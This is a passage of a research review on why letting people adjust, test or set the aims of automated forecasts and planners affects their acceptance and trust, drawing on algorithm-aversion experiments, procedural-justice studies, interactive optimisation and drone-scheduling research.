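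In all these experiments, people had only been promised control when they chose. The third main experiment, with 818 people, is closer to the situation of an operator who has already taken part in a decision. The researchers assigned participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or to adjust them freely. After ten forecasts, participants rated their satisfaction, learned how large the errors had been, and chose a method for ten more. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than those who could not, and those with a limit were as satisfied as those without one.

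Knowing about the errors did not deter them. Of the people who had adjusted within the limit, 53% chose to do so again, and 51% of those who had adjusted freely chose to keep doing so. Another option, using the model without adjustments, was chosen by 30% of the people who had been able to adjust, compared with 12% of those who had used it unchanged from the start. Having had some control seems to have made people more willing to use the model without it.

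Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge a problem with this last comparison. The people who used the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round. They learned how large the model's errors were, but not how large their own would have been, so they could easily imagine doing better. Some of the gap between 12% and 30% may therefore come from having tried the task rather than from having a say in the result.

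### Replications, and control over the process

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, for a bonus of up to £5. The model missed by about 80 bicycles on average. It was chosen by 51.1% of people when they had to use its predictions unchanged, and by 73.9% when they could move each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. The increase is close to the one in the earlier online experiment, but the 50-bicycle allowance was 63% of the model's average error, whereas the 2-percentile allowance was only 11%. The study therefore confirms that people choose a model more often when they can adjust its predictions, but it doesn't show that a tiny adjustment is enough.

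About half the participants also saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature or wind speed, affected the model's predictions. Of the people who had to make a choice, 63.9% of those who saw the charts chose the model, against 60.2% of those who did not. The difference was not significant, but with samples of this size the true effect could easily be anything from a 10-point fall to an 18-point rise. Control clearly had the larger effect here, but the charts were a weak test of the effect of understanding, because participants saw them before they knew there would be a choice, and Bohlen and colleagues did not check whether they had studied them.

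These experiments gave people outcome control. Two studies suggest that process control, such as picking the planner's aims or inputs, may be less effective. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, had 157 students forecast a share price from four factors and a random influence. A forecasting computer, which did better than the students, was available in three versions:

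| What users of the computer could do | Share choosing the computer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% |
| Change each forecast by up to €5, when the average price was €100 | 69% |
| Choose how much weight the computer gave to market sentiment | 58% |

Only the power to change the forecasts had a statistically significant effect compared with having no influence. Gubaydullina and colleagues infer that people want the final say and that a general influence on the process is not enough, but their data do not support so firm a conclusion. With about 52 people in each group, the gap between 69% and 58% could easily be chance, and the effect of choosing the weight could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 30 points. The students also knew that sentiment had only a moderate effect on the price while the other three factors had a strong one, and an operator who can set only a minor input may reasonably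 see little reason to care.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, found that process control reduced people's aversion when they could choose the training algorithm (the method that builds the model from data), but not when they could change the input factors. Giving people both process and outcome control worked no better than giving them either one alone, as one would expect if people want some control but have little use for more.

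They only partly replicated the original effect of outcome control in experiments on two recruitment sites, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), an earlier workshop account of the work, discusses how hard it is to replicate such studies with online workers. The effect has now appeared with students in two countries and with workers on more than one site, so it is probably real, but its size in any one group is hard to predict.

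Professionals are largely missing from this evidence. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms for predictions, but none of the experiments tested whether such professionals would use an algorithm if they could make small changes to its predictions. A psychologist has to defend a prediction to patients and colleagues, while a participant in an experiment loses at most a few dollars. Having more at stake might make psychologists value control more, or it might make a change of 2 percentiles seem pointless to them.

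*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect of control, but the result is harder to interpret. Pairs of participants acted as competing firms over many rounds, and the firm with the lower price won all the customers. A pricing algorithm had learned in simulations to keep its price high as long as the rival did the same, and to punish undercutting with a low price. In one group of 100 people, participants could let the algorithm set all their prices for a whole game. In a second group of 100, the algorithm recommended prices, which participants could override in any round. On average, 53% of the first group adopted the algorithm, compared with 82% of the second.

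Participants who adopted the recommending version often overrode it. When it proposed the high price, they followed it between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. Adopting it did not oblige them to follow it, as Normann and colleagues point out, and it also helped them predict a rival who used the same algorithm. People could therefore benefit from the advice without caring about control, and it is more surprising that nearly one in five turned it down. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, people who chose the model with an allowance of 2 percentiles had to stay within 2 percentiles of every forecast.

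### Voice, ownership and commitment

Long before these experiments, the psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker examined how people judge different ways of settling a legal dispute. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), they reported that people preferred procedures that let them present their own case, even if a third party made the decision. Researchers call this opportunity "voice". People might value it because they hope to influence the decision, or because being heard is itself a sign of respect.

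Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, separated the two reasons. Some students could comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, others could comment only afterwards, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than those with no say did. Both reasons therefore seem to matter. The same might be true of a drone operator who tells the planner which region to search first, although a person may find it harder to feel respected by a planner than by an experimenter.

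Giving people a say can backfire if their input doesn't affect the result. Robert Folger and colleagues reported in 1979 that people who had voiced an opinion could resent an unfair result more than people who had not, and called this the frustration effect. If a planner lets the operator choose which aim to favour but produces the same schedule whatever they choose, the operator may react similarly and come to distrust it more than a planner that offered no choice. Requests for feedback have also reduced trust in some AI systems. Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that designers might give users only the illusion of control, to keep them from making good forecasts worse. This would be dishonest, and the frustration effect is a practical reason to avoid it, because operators who use a system every day are likely to notice that their input changes nothing.

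Bohlen and colleagues suggest that adjusting a prediction may give people a sense of psychological ownership, the feeling that the final decision is theirs, but they did not measure it. The best-known evidence that people value what they helped make comes from *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012). People who had assembled a plain storage box offered $0.78 for it on average, while people who had received the same box ready-made offered $0.48. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish what they were making or had to take it apart. By analogy, an operator might value the final schedule more if it includes a task they added, but might not if the planner could not fit the task in.

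Ownership and voice cannot directly explain most of the results on adjustable forecasts, because participants chose the model before they had adjusted anything. They had not yet contributed anything they could value or had a say that could seem fair. At most, they looked forward to doing so. Only the third main experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues recorded what people chose after taking part. The other experiments show that people want control in advance, but they do not directly show that people who have exercised it accept the result more readily.

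If ownership explains acceptance, because people value a solution for the work they put into it, larger contributions should have larger effects. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) found that people felt more ownership of an AI-written short story when they had written a longer prompt for it, until the prompt was nearly as long as the story. The study measured how people felt about the text, not whether they would choose it over a better one. Still, it suggests that someone who moves a forecast by 2 percentiles is unlikely to feel that it is theirs, so ownership is a poor explanation for the effect of very small adjustments.

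Commitment may matter more once a decision has had consequences. In an experiment Barry Staw published in 1976, business students decided which division of a company should receive research money. When the chosen division did badly, students who had made the choice themselves gave it more money than students who had taken over someone else's choice. An operator who helped make a schedule might likewise stick with it after it starts to fail. This is nearly the reverse of algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make one error. This commitment would increase acceptance just when the operator ought to reconsider.

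### What the right to adjust is worth

The main objection to this view is that an adjustable forecast is more useful than a fixed one to anyone who knows something the model does not, so people may accept it for its accuracy rather than for the say it gives them. Suppose a drone operator's estimates of search times are off by 11 minutes on average and an automated planner's are off by 12. If the operator must choose one or the other, their own estimates are slightly better. But in one search out of five, the operator knows about a headwind that the planner has no data on, and correcting for it removes 15 minutes of error. These corrections reduce the planner's average error to 9 minutes, so an operator who cares only about accuracy should switch to the planner if allowed to adjust it.

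Economists call the worth of such a right its option value. The holder can use it when it helps and ignore it otherwise, so its value can't be negative. That value depends on what people believe they know, even if they are mistaken. In the bicycle experiment, 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can correct the model's shortcomings. Luck could produce much the same result, since small random changes to 20 predictions will improve on the model fairly often. But a participant who expected to beat the model had good reason to choose the adjustable version.

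The second experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues allows a rough check, because its pay rules limit what an adjustment could earn. A hypothetical participant knows which eight of the 20 students the model has misjudged by more than 10 percentiles, and in which direction. They move each of those forecasts as far as they can, which lowers the average error by 8/20 of the allowance. The table starts from the model's usual average error of 17.5 and also gives the lowest average error anyone could reach by moving all 20 forecasts in the right direction.

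| Allowance, in percentiles | Average error after correcting 8 forecasts | Bonus | Lowest possible average error | Bonus | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 20 cents | 17.5 | 20 cents | 47% |
| 2 | 16.7 | 20 cents | 15.5 | 20 cents | 68% |
| 5 | 15.5 | 20 cents | 12.5 | 30 cents | 71% |
| 10 | 13.5 | 30 cents | 7.5 | 40 cents | 71% |

With an allowance of 2, even someone who was right about every student would normally earn no more than they would from the fixed model. But the model's average error would vary from one set of 20 students to another. If it happened to be 16, a reduction of 2 would bring it below 15 and earn another 10 cents. That gain is small and requires nearly perfect knowledge, yet the share choosing the model still rose by 21 percentage points.

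If participants thought they knew a lot, the shares should also have kept rising as the allowance grew. Someone with the knowledge in the table gains five times as much accuracy from an allowance of 10 as from an allowance of 2, but the shares for those allowances differed by only 3 points. With roughly 200 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate increase, but probably not one as large as the jump from no allowance to 2 percentiles.

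But option value also predicts that people who think they know only a little will be nearly indifferent to how far they may adjust the forecasts. Suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 17.5 percentiles, and a participant guesses the direction of each error correctly 60% of the time. Large adjustments do not help, because they overshoot small errors and add more error when the guess is wrong. If the participant moves every forecast by the same amount, the best amount is between 4 and 5 percentiles, which lowers the average error by about 0.46 percentiles. A limit of 2 already allows a reduction of 0.31, and raising the limit from 5 to 10 adds nothing.

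Participants' indifference to the size of the adjustment therefore does not refute the objection on its own. It rules out the possibility that they expected to make large, reliable corrections, but they may still have expected to make small, uncertain ones. The right to make such corrections was worth very little money. In this experiment 5 percentiles were worth 10 cents, so reducing the error by 0.46 percentiles was worth about 1 cent. For 1 cent to change the choice of a fifth of the participants, a great many of them would have had to see almost no difference between the model's forecasts and their own. A wish for some control is the more plausible explanation, although people may also have liked the idea of correcting the model without working out what that was worth.

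The way people used the allowance fits at least two explanations. They moved forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles when the limit was 2, by 2.6 when it was 5 and by 5.0 when it was 10. Someone who wanted to move a forecast by 5 percentiles should have used all of a smaller allowance, so it looks as if people mainly wanted to make some change, whatever its size. But the averages would be similar if people left some forecasts alone and moved others to the limit, as someone who knew about a few particular students would.

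The instructions may also have widened the gap. In the first experiment, participants given the fixed model had to type that they could not change its estimates, to show that they had understood, while those with an allowance typed that they could. Typing out the restriction may have led some people to reject the fixed model over a limit they would hardly have noticed in ordinary use. That would also be a reaction to losing control, but a weaker one than the percentages suggest.

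Two other findings count against option value. In the share-price experiment by Gubaydullina and colleagues, people who used the computer's forecasts unchanged earned €10.00 on average, and those who could adjust them earned €9.99. The right to adjust brought no financial benefit, though people may have expected one. Such an expectation is harder to use as an explanation for the study by Cheng and Chouldechova, in which choosing the training algorithm reduced aversion but choosing the inputs did not. Most people probably know more about which facts help to predict an outcome than about which statistical method suits the data, so if they wanted control in order to use their knowledge, choosing the inputs should have appealed to them more.

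People's wish for control over a decision can be modest, and they will apparently give up a say for a sufficiently better result. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked 211 people to imagine investing part of their income through either an algorithm or a human expert. The expected return was 3% or 21%, and the investor either had the final say or did not. On a seven-point scale of preference for the algorithm, a final say over its decisions added 0.5 points, while the higher return added 2.4. If preference rises steadily with the return, the final say was worth about 4 percentage points of return. The exact figure means little, because the participants had no money at stake and 21% is an unusually attractive return.

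The clearest way to separate a wish for control from option value is to ask people what they expect to earn from each choice, as Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) did in *The Control Premium*. Participants estimated how likely they and a partner were to answer different quiz questions correctly, then bet on one of the two answers. They bet on themselves more often than their own estimates justified, and on average gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to do so. The partner was a person and the bet was all or nothing, so the result does not show what someone would pay to change a machine's solution slightly. Asking operators the same questions before they chose between a fixed planner and an adjustable one would show how much of the extra acceptance is due to control itself.

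## The view that taking part lets people judge the solution

An operator who changes an automated schedule learns something about how good it was. If a drone operator swaps two tasks and the planner's score falls, they have some evidence that the original order was sensible, and if the score rises, they know that a better order was available. People who take part may therefore accept a solution because they have tested it and found it good, whether or not they care about having a say.

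This explanation comes mainly from researchers in interactive optimisation, in which a person and an algorithm work on a planning problem together. Even an optimal schedule is of limited use to someone who can't justify or change it. Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001), in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, give the example of someone who draws up a monthly work schedule. She has to explain it to the employees and change it as new needs arise, and she probably can't tell the computer everything she knows about what makes a schedule good. Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2003), in *Human-Guided Search*, add that planners may need to justify a solution to people whose cooperation they depend on, and that a truck may break down and force a change.

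These are reasons for wanting people to understand a solution, but a good explanation might also give them that understanding. Scott and colleagues further claim that people are more likely to understand a solution if they helped create it.

### Human-guided search

The system behind this claim plans delivery routes. Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2000), in *Human-Guided Simple Search*, introduced it for a problem in which trucks with limited capacity must reach each customer within a set time window. The aim is to use as few trucks and as little driving as possible. As Scott and colleagues describe it, a session goes like this:

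1. The operator starts with a schedule that an algorithm has already spent hours computing. A map shows each truck's route in a different colour.
2. The operator gives each customer a high, medium or low "mobility". The algorithm may move only high-mobility customers, and only to routes that have no low-mobility customers on them.
3. The operator starts a search. The algorithm tries out moves and reports how much the best one so far would improve the schedule.
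4. The operator stops the search when they choose, and the system makes the best move it has found.
5. The operator keeps the new schedule or goes back to an earlier one, and then tries another part of the map.

The operator can also move a customer by hand, after which the system reorders the two affected routes.

Suppose the operator is happy with the routes that serve 50 of 100 customers. If the operator gives those 50 customers low mobility, the number of groups of three customers that the algorithm might move falls from 161,700 to 19,600, so the algorithm can examine the remaining routes much more thoroughly.

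This kind of guidance can save a lot of computing time. In *Human-Guided Tabu Search*, Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2002) had seven people guide a search algorithm on two kinds of problem. The algorithm temporarily blocks recent moves from being undone, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same solutions. Ten minutes of guided search gave results about as good as 70 minutes of unguided search. The guidance therefore helped, but the result does not show whether people understood or trusted the solutions.

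Participants may not have been able to tell much about a solution just by looking at it. Scott and colleagues showed three experienced users ten schedules of 100 customers each and asked them to pick out customers who could be part of an improving move. The users were right 9%, 16% and 19% of the time, compared with 11% for random picks. One of them called the task "brutal". The same users did better when they watched the algorithm's progress and decided when to stop it. They stopped after just under a minute on average and got between 74% and 81% of the improvement available in two minutes, compared with 68% for always stopping at 60 seconds. With only three users, these figures are a rough guide, but they suggest that an operator learns more about a schedule by trying to improve it than by inspecting it.

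### Five kinds of interaction

Human-guided search is one of five main kinds of interactive optimisation in a 2015 review by David Meignan and colleagues. *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2022) summarises all five. They differ in what a person could learn from them about the quality of a solution, as the last column of the table suggests.

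| Kind | What the person does | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | Changes the constraints, aims or settings and runs the algorithm again from the start | How much the result depends on a setting |
| Reoptimisation | Changes the solution by hand, in some systems with the algorithm then improving the rest around those changes | Whether a particular change makes the solution better |
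| Multi-objective optimisation | Balances conflicting aims | How much of one aim they must give up for another |
| Evolutionary algorithms | Judges candidate solutions, from which the algorithm develops new ones | Which candidates they prefer |
| Human-guided search | Directs the algorithm to part of the problem | Whether more searching there would help |

Meignan's group also distinguished between people who help the algorithm search and people who supply knowledge that the model of the problem lacks. In *Classification of Human Enrichment and Refinement in Interactive Optimization*, Zhang, Pazour and colleagues (2023) examined 28 papers in which people supplied knowledge. In 21 of them, people only adjusted values already in the model, such as the importance of an aim. In the other seven, they could also change the model's structure, for example by adding a constraint because a supplier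 closes at weekends. Someone who only adjusts values need not look closely at the resulting schedule, so much of what researchers call interaction may teach people little about how good a solution is.

### A claim without a test

For about two decades, researchers described greater trust as a known advantage of interactive systems. Klau and colleagues claim in both of their papers that people can better trust, justify and modify solutions they helped construct. *The HuGS Platform*, which presents the software for building such systems, makes a similar case. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues still cited people's need to understand and trust solutions as a reason for interactive methods.

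Liu and colleagues found that user studies had measured the quality of solutions and the time people took to reach them, but not trust. The one exception they knew of was their own study of eight oncology professionals, who used an interactive tool to place radioactive seeds for treating prostate cancer. Participants seemed to gain trust in a form of treatment that was new to most of them, but showed little sign of trusting the algorithm more.

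A related idea is that people will trust a solution if they can see how the algorithm reached it. *Increasing Trust in Meta-Heuristics by Using MAP-Elites* (Urquhart, Guckert and Powers, 2019) proposed showing users a solution's history to explain why it was one of those offered. Lee and See had likewise recommended that designers show intermediate results in a form operators can understand. Liu and colleagues tested this idea, then tested whether changing a solution had a different effect.

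### Watching the algorithm work

In both experiments, a company sends electricians from a depot to customers, each of whom needs a visit within a certain time window. The aim is to minimise the total distance travelled. Participants saw the routes on a map, a timeline for each electrician and the total distance.

The researchers computed all the schedules in advance and presented them as the work of different solvers (optimising programs). The good solver gave the best schedule found in up to 30 minutes of computing. The poor solver's schedules were 30% worse, so if the good schedule required 100 km of driving, the poor one required about 130 km. Participants did not know what distance was achievable.

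The first experiment had 28 participants, half of whom knew something about optimisation or vehicle routing. Everyone judged both solvers with and without feedback on the solver's progress. The feedback was an animation of the successively better schedules the solver found, with a line chart of their total distances. For each solver, participants rated four schedules from 1 to 7 and then answered seven questions on the same scale, including how well they understood the solver's strategy and how much they trusted it overall.

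Feedback significantly raised trust in the poor solver but not in the good one, which already had high ratings. It raised ratings of the poor solver's schedules too, although the schedules were no better. Without feedback, 5 of the 28 participants trusted the poor solver more than the good one. With feedback, 13 did, including some of the experts. Feedback also made participants feel that they understood both solvers better.

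The design of the chart probably contributed to this. In pilot tests, people were quick to judge a solver by how steeply the line fell, so Liu and colleagues adjusted the scale to make the slope look similar for every solver. This removed a cue that might have misled people, but it left little in the chart to distinguish a good solver from a poor one. The line fell for every solver, because a solver reported a new schedule only when it beat the previous one. One participant took this as a good sign, saying "I can see that it is decreasing always". A chart that compared each schedule with the best distance possible might have had the opposite effect, but a planner that could calculate that distance would usually have no need to offer a worse schedule.

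Seeing how a system works sometimes exposes a bad one. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) in which people's trust in a poor classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, dropped substantially after they saw its explanations. Those participants knew enough about the subject to recognise a bad reason for a classification. The animation of the electricians' routes gave people nothing comparable to check.

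### Changing the schedule

The second experiment added a medium solver, whose schedules were 15% worse than the good solver's. Its 30 participants formed three groups of ten, each with five experts. The first group could only look at the schedules. The second could change them by dragging customers to a different place in a route or to a different electrician, and saw the new total distance at once. The third could do the same, and also had a button that put one electrician's visits in the best possible order. Everyone judged six schedules from each solver, with up to five minutes per schedule.

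Participants who could change the schedules often found improvements to the bad ones.

| Solver | Schedules improved by hand, out of 6 | Schedules improved with the button available, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | Almost none (one improvement in the whole group) |
| Medium | 2.4 on average | About 3 |
| Poor | 3.6 on average | About 5 |

People with the button trusted the good solver more and the medium solver less than people who could only look did. Trust in the poor solver did not differ significantly between the groups, probably because people could see that it was poor just by looking. Half of those who could only look trusted the medium solver more than the good one, but none of those with the button did. One participant said, "Verifying makes you confident. Confidence leads to trust." Participants explained that failing to find a better schedule had convinced them that the solver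 was good.

There is less evidence that changing schedules by hand, without the button, helps people judge the solution. People who did this trusted the good solver significantly more than the medium one, while those who could only look at the schedules did not. But when Liu and colleagues compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference in trust in any of the solvers. Even the results for the button are fairly fragile. The two differences in trust had p-values of 0.040 and 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and each group had only ten people. The results are more credible because the differences went in opposite directions for the good and medium solvers, as the theory predicts, and ratings of the schedules themselves showed the same pattern. Participants also had nothing to lose by trusting a bad solver, which may matter a good deal when applying the results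 to real operators.

Being able to change schedules made participants' trust more accurate, but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood the solvers. The animation had made them feel that they understood more, while their trust became less accurate. The usual argument for interactive systems is that taking part brings understanding, which brings trust. In these experiments, changing schedules seems instead to have given people evidence about quality.

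The evidence from any one schedule was weak, however. Suppose an operator thinks that a schedule is equally likely to come from the good, medium or poor solver, and then fails to improve it by hand. At the average rates in the experiment, operators would fail to improve 100% of good schedules, 60% of medium ones and 40% of poor ones, so the chance that the schedule is good rises from 33% to 100 / (100 + 60 + 40) = 50%. With the button, it would rise to about 60%. If the operator failed with six schedules in a row from the same solver, and the attempts were independent, the chance that the solver is good would be about 95%. This kind of testing is therefore much more useful for deciding whether to trust a planner in general than for deciding whether to approve a particular schedule.

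People can also improve a schedule and still be left with a bad one. Participants with the button shortened the poor solver's routes by 10.5% on average. That reduction would take a 130 km schedule to about 116 km, still 16% longer than the good solver's. An operator who has just removed 14 km may feel that the schedule is now sound, especially if working on it also makes them value it more.

### Accepting good schedules and refusing bad ones

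If people accept solutions because taking part lets them judge them, taking part should make people accept more good solutions and fewer bad ones. If they accept solutions because they wanted a say, taking part should make them accept more of both. If taking part works by bringing the solution closer to what people wanted, acceptance should depend on how close the solution is, even among solutions of equal quality.

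An experiment that counts only total approvals can easily miss an improvement in operators' judgment, because extra approvals of good schedules can offset fewer approvals of bad ones. Suppose operators who cannot change schedules approve 70% of good ones and 60% of bad ones, while operators who can test them approve 85% of good ones and 35% of bad ones.

| Operators | Total approved if 80% of schedules are good | Total approved if 40% of schedules are good |
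|---|---|---|
| Cannot change schedules | 68% | 64% |
| Can test them by making changes | 75% | 55% |

Operators who judge solutions better accept more of them from a good planner and fewer from a bad one, which looks like a general change in their willingness to accept automated solutions. Researchers who want to separate the explanations therefore need to vary the quality of the solutions, as Liu and colleagues did, and count approvals of good and bad solutions separately.

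Liu and colleagues measured trust and perceived quality but did not ask anyone to adopt a schedule, so their results match the prediction only if acceptance follows trust, and the link between the two is often weak. It is also unclear whether acceptance should refer to the solver's original schedule or to the version the participant has edited. Someone who improves a medium-quality schedule may trust the solver less and refuse its original proposal, but approve their own version. A study that recorded only the final decision would therefore find higher acceptance than one that recorded the response to the original proposal.

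Judgement cannot explain most of Dietvorst and colleagues' results on adjustable forecasts either, because most participants made their choice before they had any forecasts to test. The wish for a say may matter when people decide whether to use a system, and the ability to judge its output may matter once they see it.

### What-if tools and interactive explanations

A what-if tool lets a person check how changing one thing would affect a result. For example, they could drag a customer to another route and see the new distance. Recent studies have mostly examined explanations of AI advice, and many of these explanations let people question a system but not test whether it is right.

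*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational assistant that people could ask for explanations. People who used the assistant understood the AI system better and trusted it more. But both groups clearly over-relied on the AI, and more so when large language models (AI systems that generate text) made the conversation richer. Asking a system for its reasons does not give a person an independent check on its answer. The result resembles that of the animation experiment, even though people took a much more active part.

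Counterfactual explanations come closer to a what-if tool, because they tell people how the inputs would have to differ for the AI to give another answer. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested one version that gives single values and another that gives ranges. Only the ranges made people rely on the AI significantly more than a control group did. When the researchers hid key facts about the cases, this difference disappeared, and all the groups relied on the AI in most cases. This weakens the case for using such explanations to help operators who lack information, who need them most. Greater reliance is also evidence of better judgement only if it is limited to correct advice.

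Giving people reasons against the advice has had more promising results. *Adjust for Trust* tested counter-explanations, or arguments that the AI might be wrong, by showing them only when people's trust was high. In those high-trust cases, over-reliance fell by 10–23% and the accuracy of final decisions improved by 8–20%. Showing counter-explanations every time was less effective, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than when they saw none. The paper suggests that people may examine such arguments less closely if they see them all the time. The same could happen with a what-if button on every schedule.

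Few of these experiments involve plans that people can change. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants saw plans for getting from a starting state to a goal. Depending on the planner, they then watched the plan's consequences, read an explanation of it or chose the point from which the planner should refine it. The study compares watching, explaining and taking part almost directly, but it cannot measure how the explanation or the refinement changed acceptance, because participants gave an initial decision to accept or reject the plan only in the version that showed consequences. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) examines the claim about repair. Its participants revised faulty or inefficient work schedules with and without an explanation tool, and the researchers checked whether each revised schedule was feasible and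 optimal, which tests understanding better than asking people whether they understand a schedule.

### When people can judge by testing

People can test a solution by changing it only if they can tell whether the change improved it. The electricians' schedules were nearly ideal for this, since every change produced a new total distance and shorter was always better. Liu and colleagues expect the method to work less well when a plan has several competing aims. If a drone operator's change finds one more target but leaves a search area uncovered for ten minutes, the operator may not know whether the schedule has improved. Liu and colleagues also doubt that the method suits machine-learning predictions. A person can change a forecast, but the screen won't show whether the new number is more accurate.

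The changes people try also tend to be small. A schedule that can't be improved by moving one customer may still be far from the best, because improving it would take many moves at once. Re-solving can find improvements only among the changes the algorithm tests. The button in the experiment reordered one electrician's visits, so it could not reveal that the customers should have gone to different electricians.

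Exploring a solution also takes time. Participants in the animation experiment spent nearly 100 seconds on each schedule, even though they could not change anything. In the later experiment, non-experts took significantly longer when they could make changes, while experts took about the same time either way. The work can be tiring as well. Scott and colleagues had two beginners guide searches over two days. One beginner's performance declined towards the end of each day, which he attributed to fatigue.

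Finally, a tool that recalculates the planner's own score can show only whether the planner did well by its own formula. Suppose fuel is short, but the drone planner's formula gives it no weight. The operator tries several changes that would save fuel, and the score falls each time, so the planner looks excellent by this test. An operator who knows about the shortage should still reject the schedule, and changing the formula would work better than continuing to move tasks around.

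## The view that taking part makes the solution fit the operator's aims

If fuel is short and the drone operator gives it more weight in the planner's formula, the planner will tend to propose schedules that save fuel, and the operator will have less reason to refuse them. Taking part may therefore increase acceptance because the operator gets a schedule closer to the one they wanted, even if they don't enjoy having a say or learn anything about how good the planner is.

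Automated planners often leave out things that operators care about, because designers can include only the aims they thought of and could measure. Clare and colleagues describe two projects with this problem. The developers of the Air Force satellite scheduler argued that it was difficult to write down everything a human scheduler considers, partly because some of the information never reaches the computer. In a project by Hanson and colleagues, operators who scheduled drones with an algorithm thought more about their overall goals than about numbers. Hanson's team expected that letting operators give the algorithm those goals would increase their trust and produce solutions closer to what they wanted.

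A closer match between the solution and the operator's aims should matter mainly in tasks where people's aims differ. In the online forecasting experiments, everyone wanted accurate forecasts, which may be one reason control over the process had uncertain effects there.

### How weights decide which schedule wins

In its simplest form, an objective function scores a schedule on each aim, multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up:

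score = (weight 1 × result on aim 1) + (weight 2 × result on aim 2) + …

Suppose two drone schedules differ only in how much of the map they cover and how many known targets they track. On a scale from 0 to 1, schedule A scores 0.8 for coverage and 0.3 for tracking, while schedule B scores 0.4 and 0.9. In the simulator that Clare and colleagues used, an aim has a weight of 1.0 if the operator selects it and 0.05 if not.

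| Aims the operator selects | Score of schedule A | Score of schedule B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.815 | 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.445 | A |
| Tracking | 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.34 | 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.9 = 0.92 | B |
| Both | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | B |

The schedules are the same in every row, and only the weights differ. An operator ordered to track every target would refuse A and accept B. They can get the planner to propose B by selecting tracking, and their acceptance rate will then rise even if their opinion of the planner does not.

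The one exception to the weight of 0.05 is destroying hostile targets, which gets a weight of 0 when the operator has not selected it. With any positive weight, a schedule that included an attack would score slightly higher than the same schedule without it, so the planner might schedule attacks that nobody had asked for.

On-off choices limit what an operator can express. Someone who considers coverage twice as important as tracking should prefer A, which scores 2 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.9 against 2 × 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.7 for B. But if they select both aims, the planner weights them equally and proposes B. If they select only coverage, they get A, but from then on the planner almost ignores tracking. Clare and colleagues chose on-off settings because people who adjust a number from a starting value often adjust it too little. They suggested that later versions might let operators rank the aims or rate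 each one as high, medium or low.

Even with the right weights, an operator may not get the schedule they have in mind. The simulator's vehicles divide the work by bidding for tasks. Each vehicle bids according to how much a task would add to the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder gets the task. Changing one weight can change many bids at once, and the operator cannot directly assign a task to a particular vehicle.

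### Drone operators with fixed aims, one aim or several

The experiment by Clare and colleagues had 30 participants, mostly students, only one of whom had any military experience. They were split into three groups of ten. One group used a planner with fixed aims, one could choose a single aim at a time from the list of five, and one could select any combination. Everyone flew two 20-minute missions with ten hidden targets each. The orders stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other, from covering as much area as possible, to searching two particular regions, to tracking all targets closely, and finally to destroying the hostile ones. The participant with the best results won a $100 gift card.

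| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Highest with several aims; no significant difference between the other groups |
| Own rating of performance | Highest with several aims; no significant difference between the other groups |
| Satisfaction with the planner's schedules | No significant difference |
| Correct answers to questions about the mission | Highest with several aims, although the difference from fixed aims just missed significance |
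| Correct reclassification of unknown targets from new intelligence | Lowest with fixed aims |
| Area searched, targets found and tracked, hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

If participants who chose the aims had received schedules that fitted better, they should have been more satisfied with them. Satisfaction is the measure closest to what the explanation predicts, and it did not differ significantly between the groups. With ten people in each group, and each person rating only the version they had used, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. But the groups did differ clearly in their confidence, which the same people rated on the same five-point scale.

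Confidence and self-rated performance reflect the operator at least as much as the planner. An operator who feels more capable may even be less willing to accept a machine's proposals, if Lee and Moray were right about trust and self-confidence. Clare and colleagues did not report how often each group accepted the planner's schedules, so their experiment supports the explanation only indirectly. Their tests on ratings and awareness also treated the 60 missions as if 60 different people had flown them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The differences in confidence and self-rated performance between several aims and fixed aims would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the differences in awareness may not.

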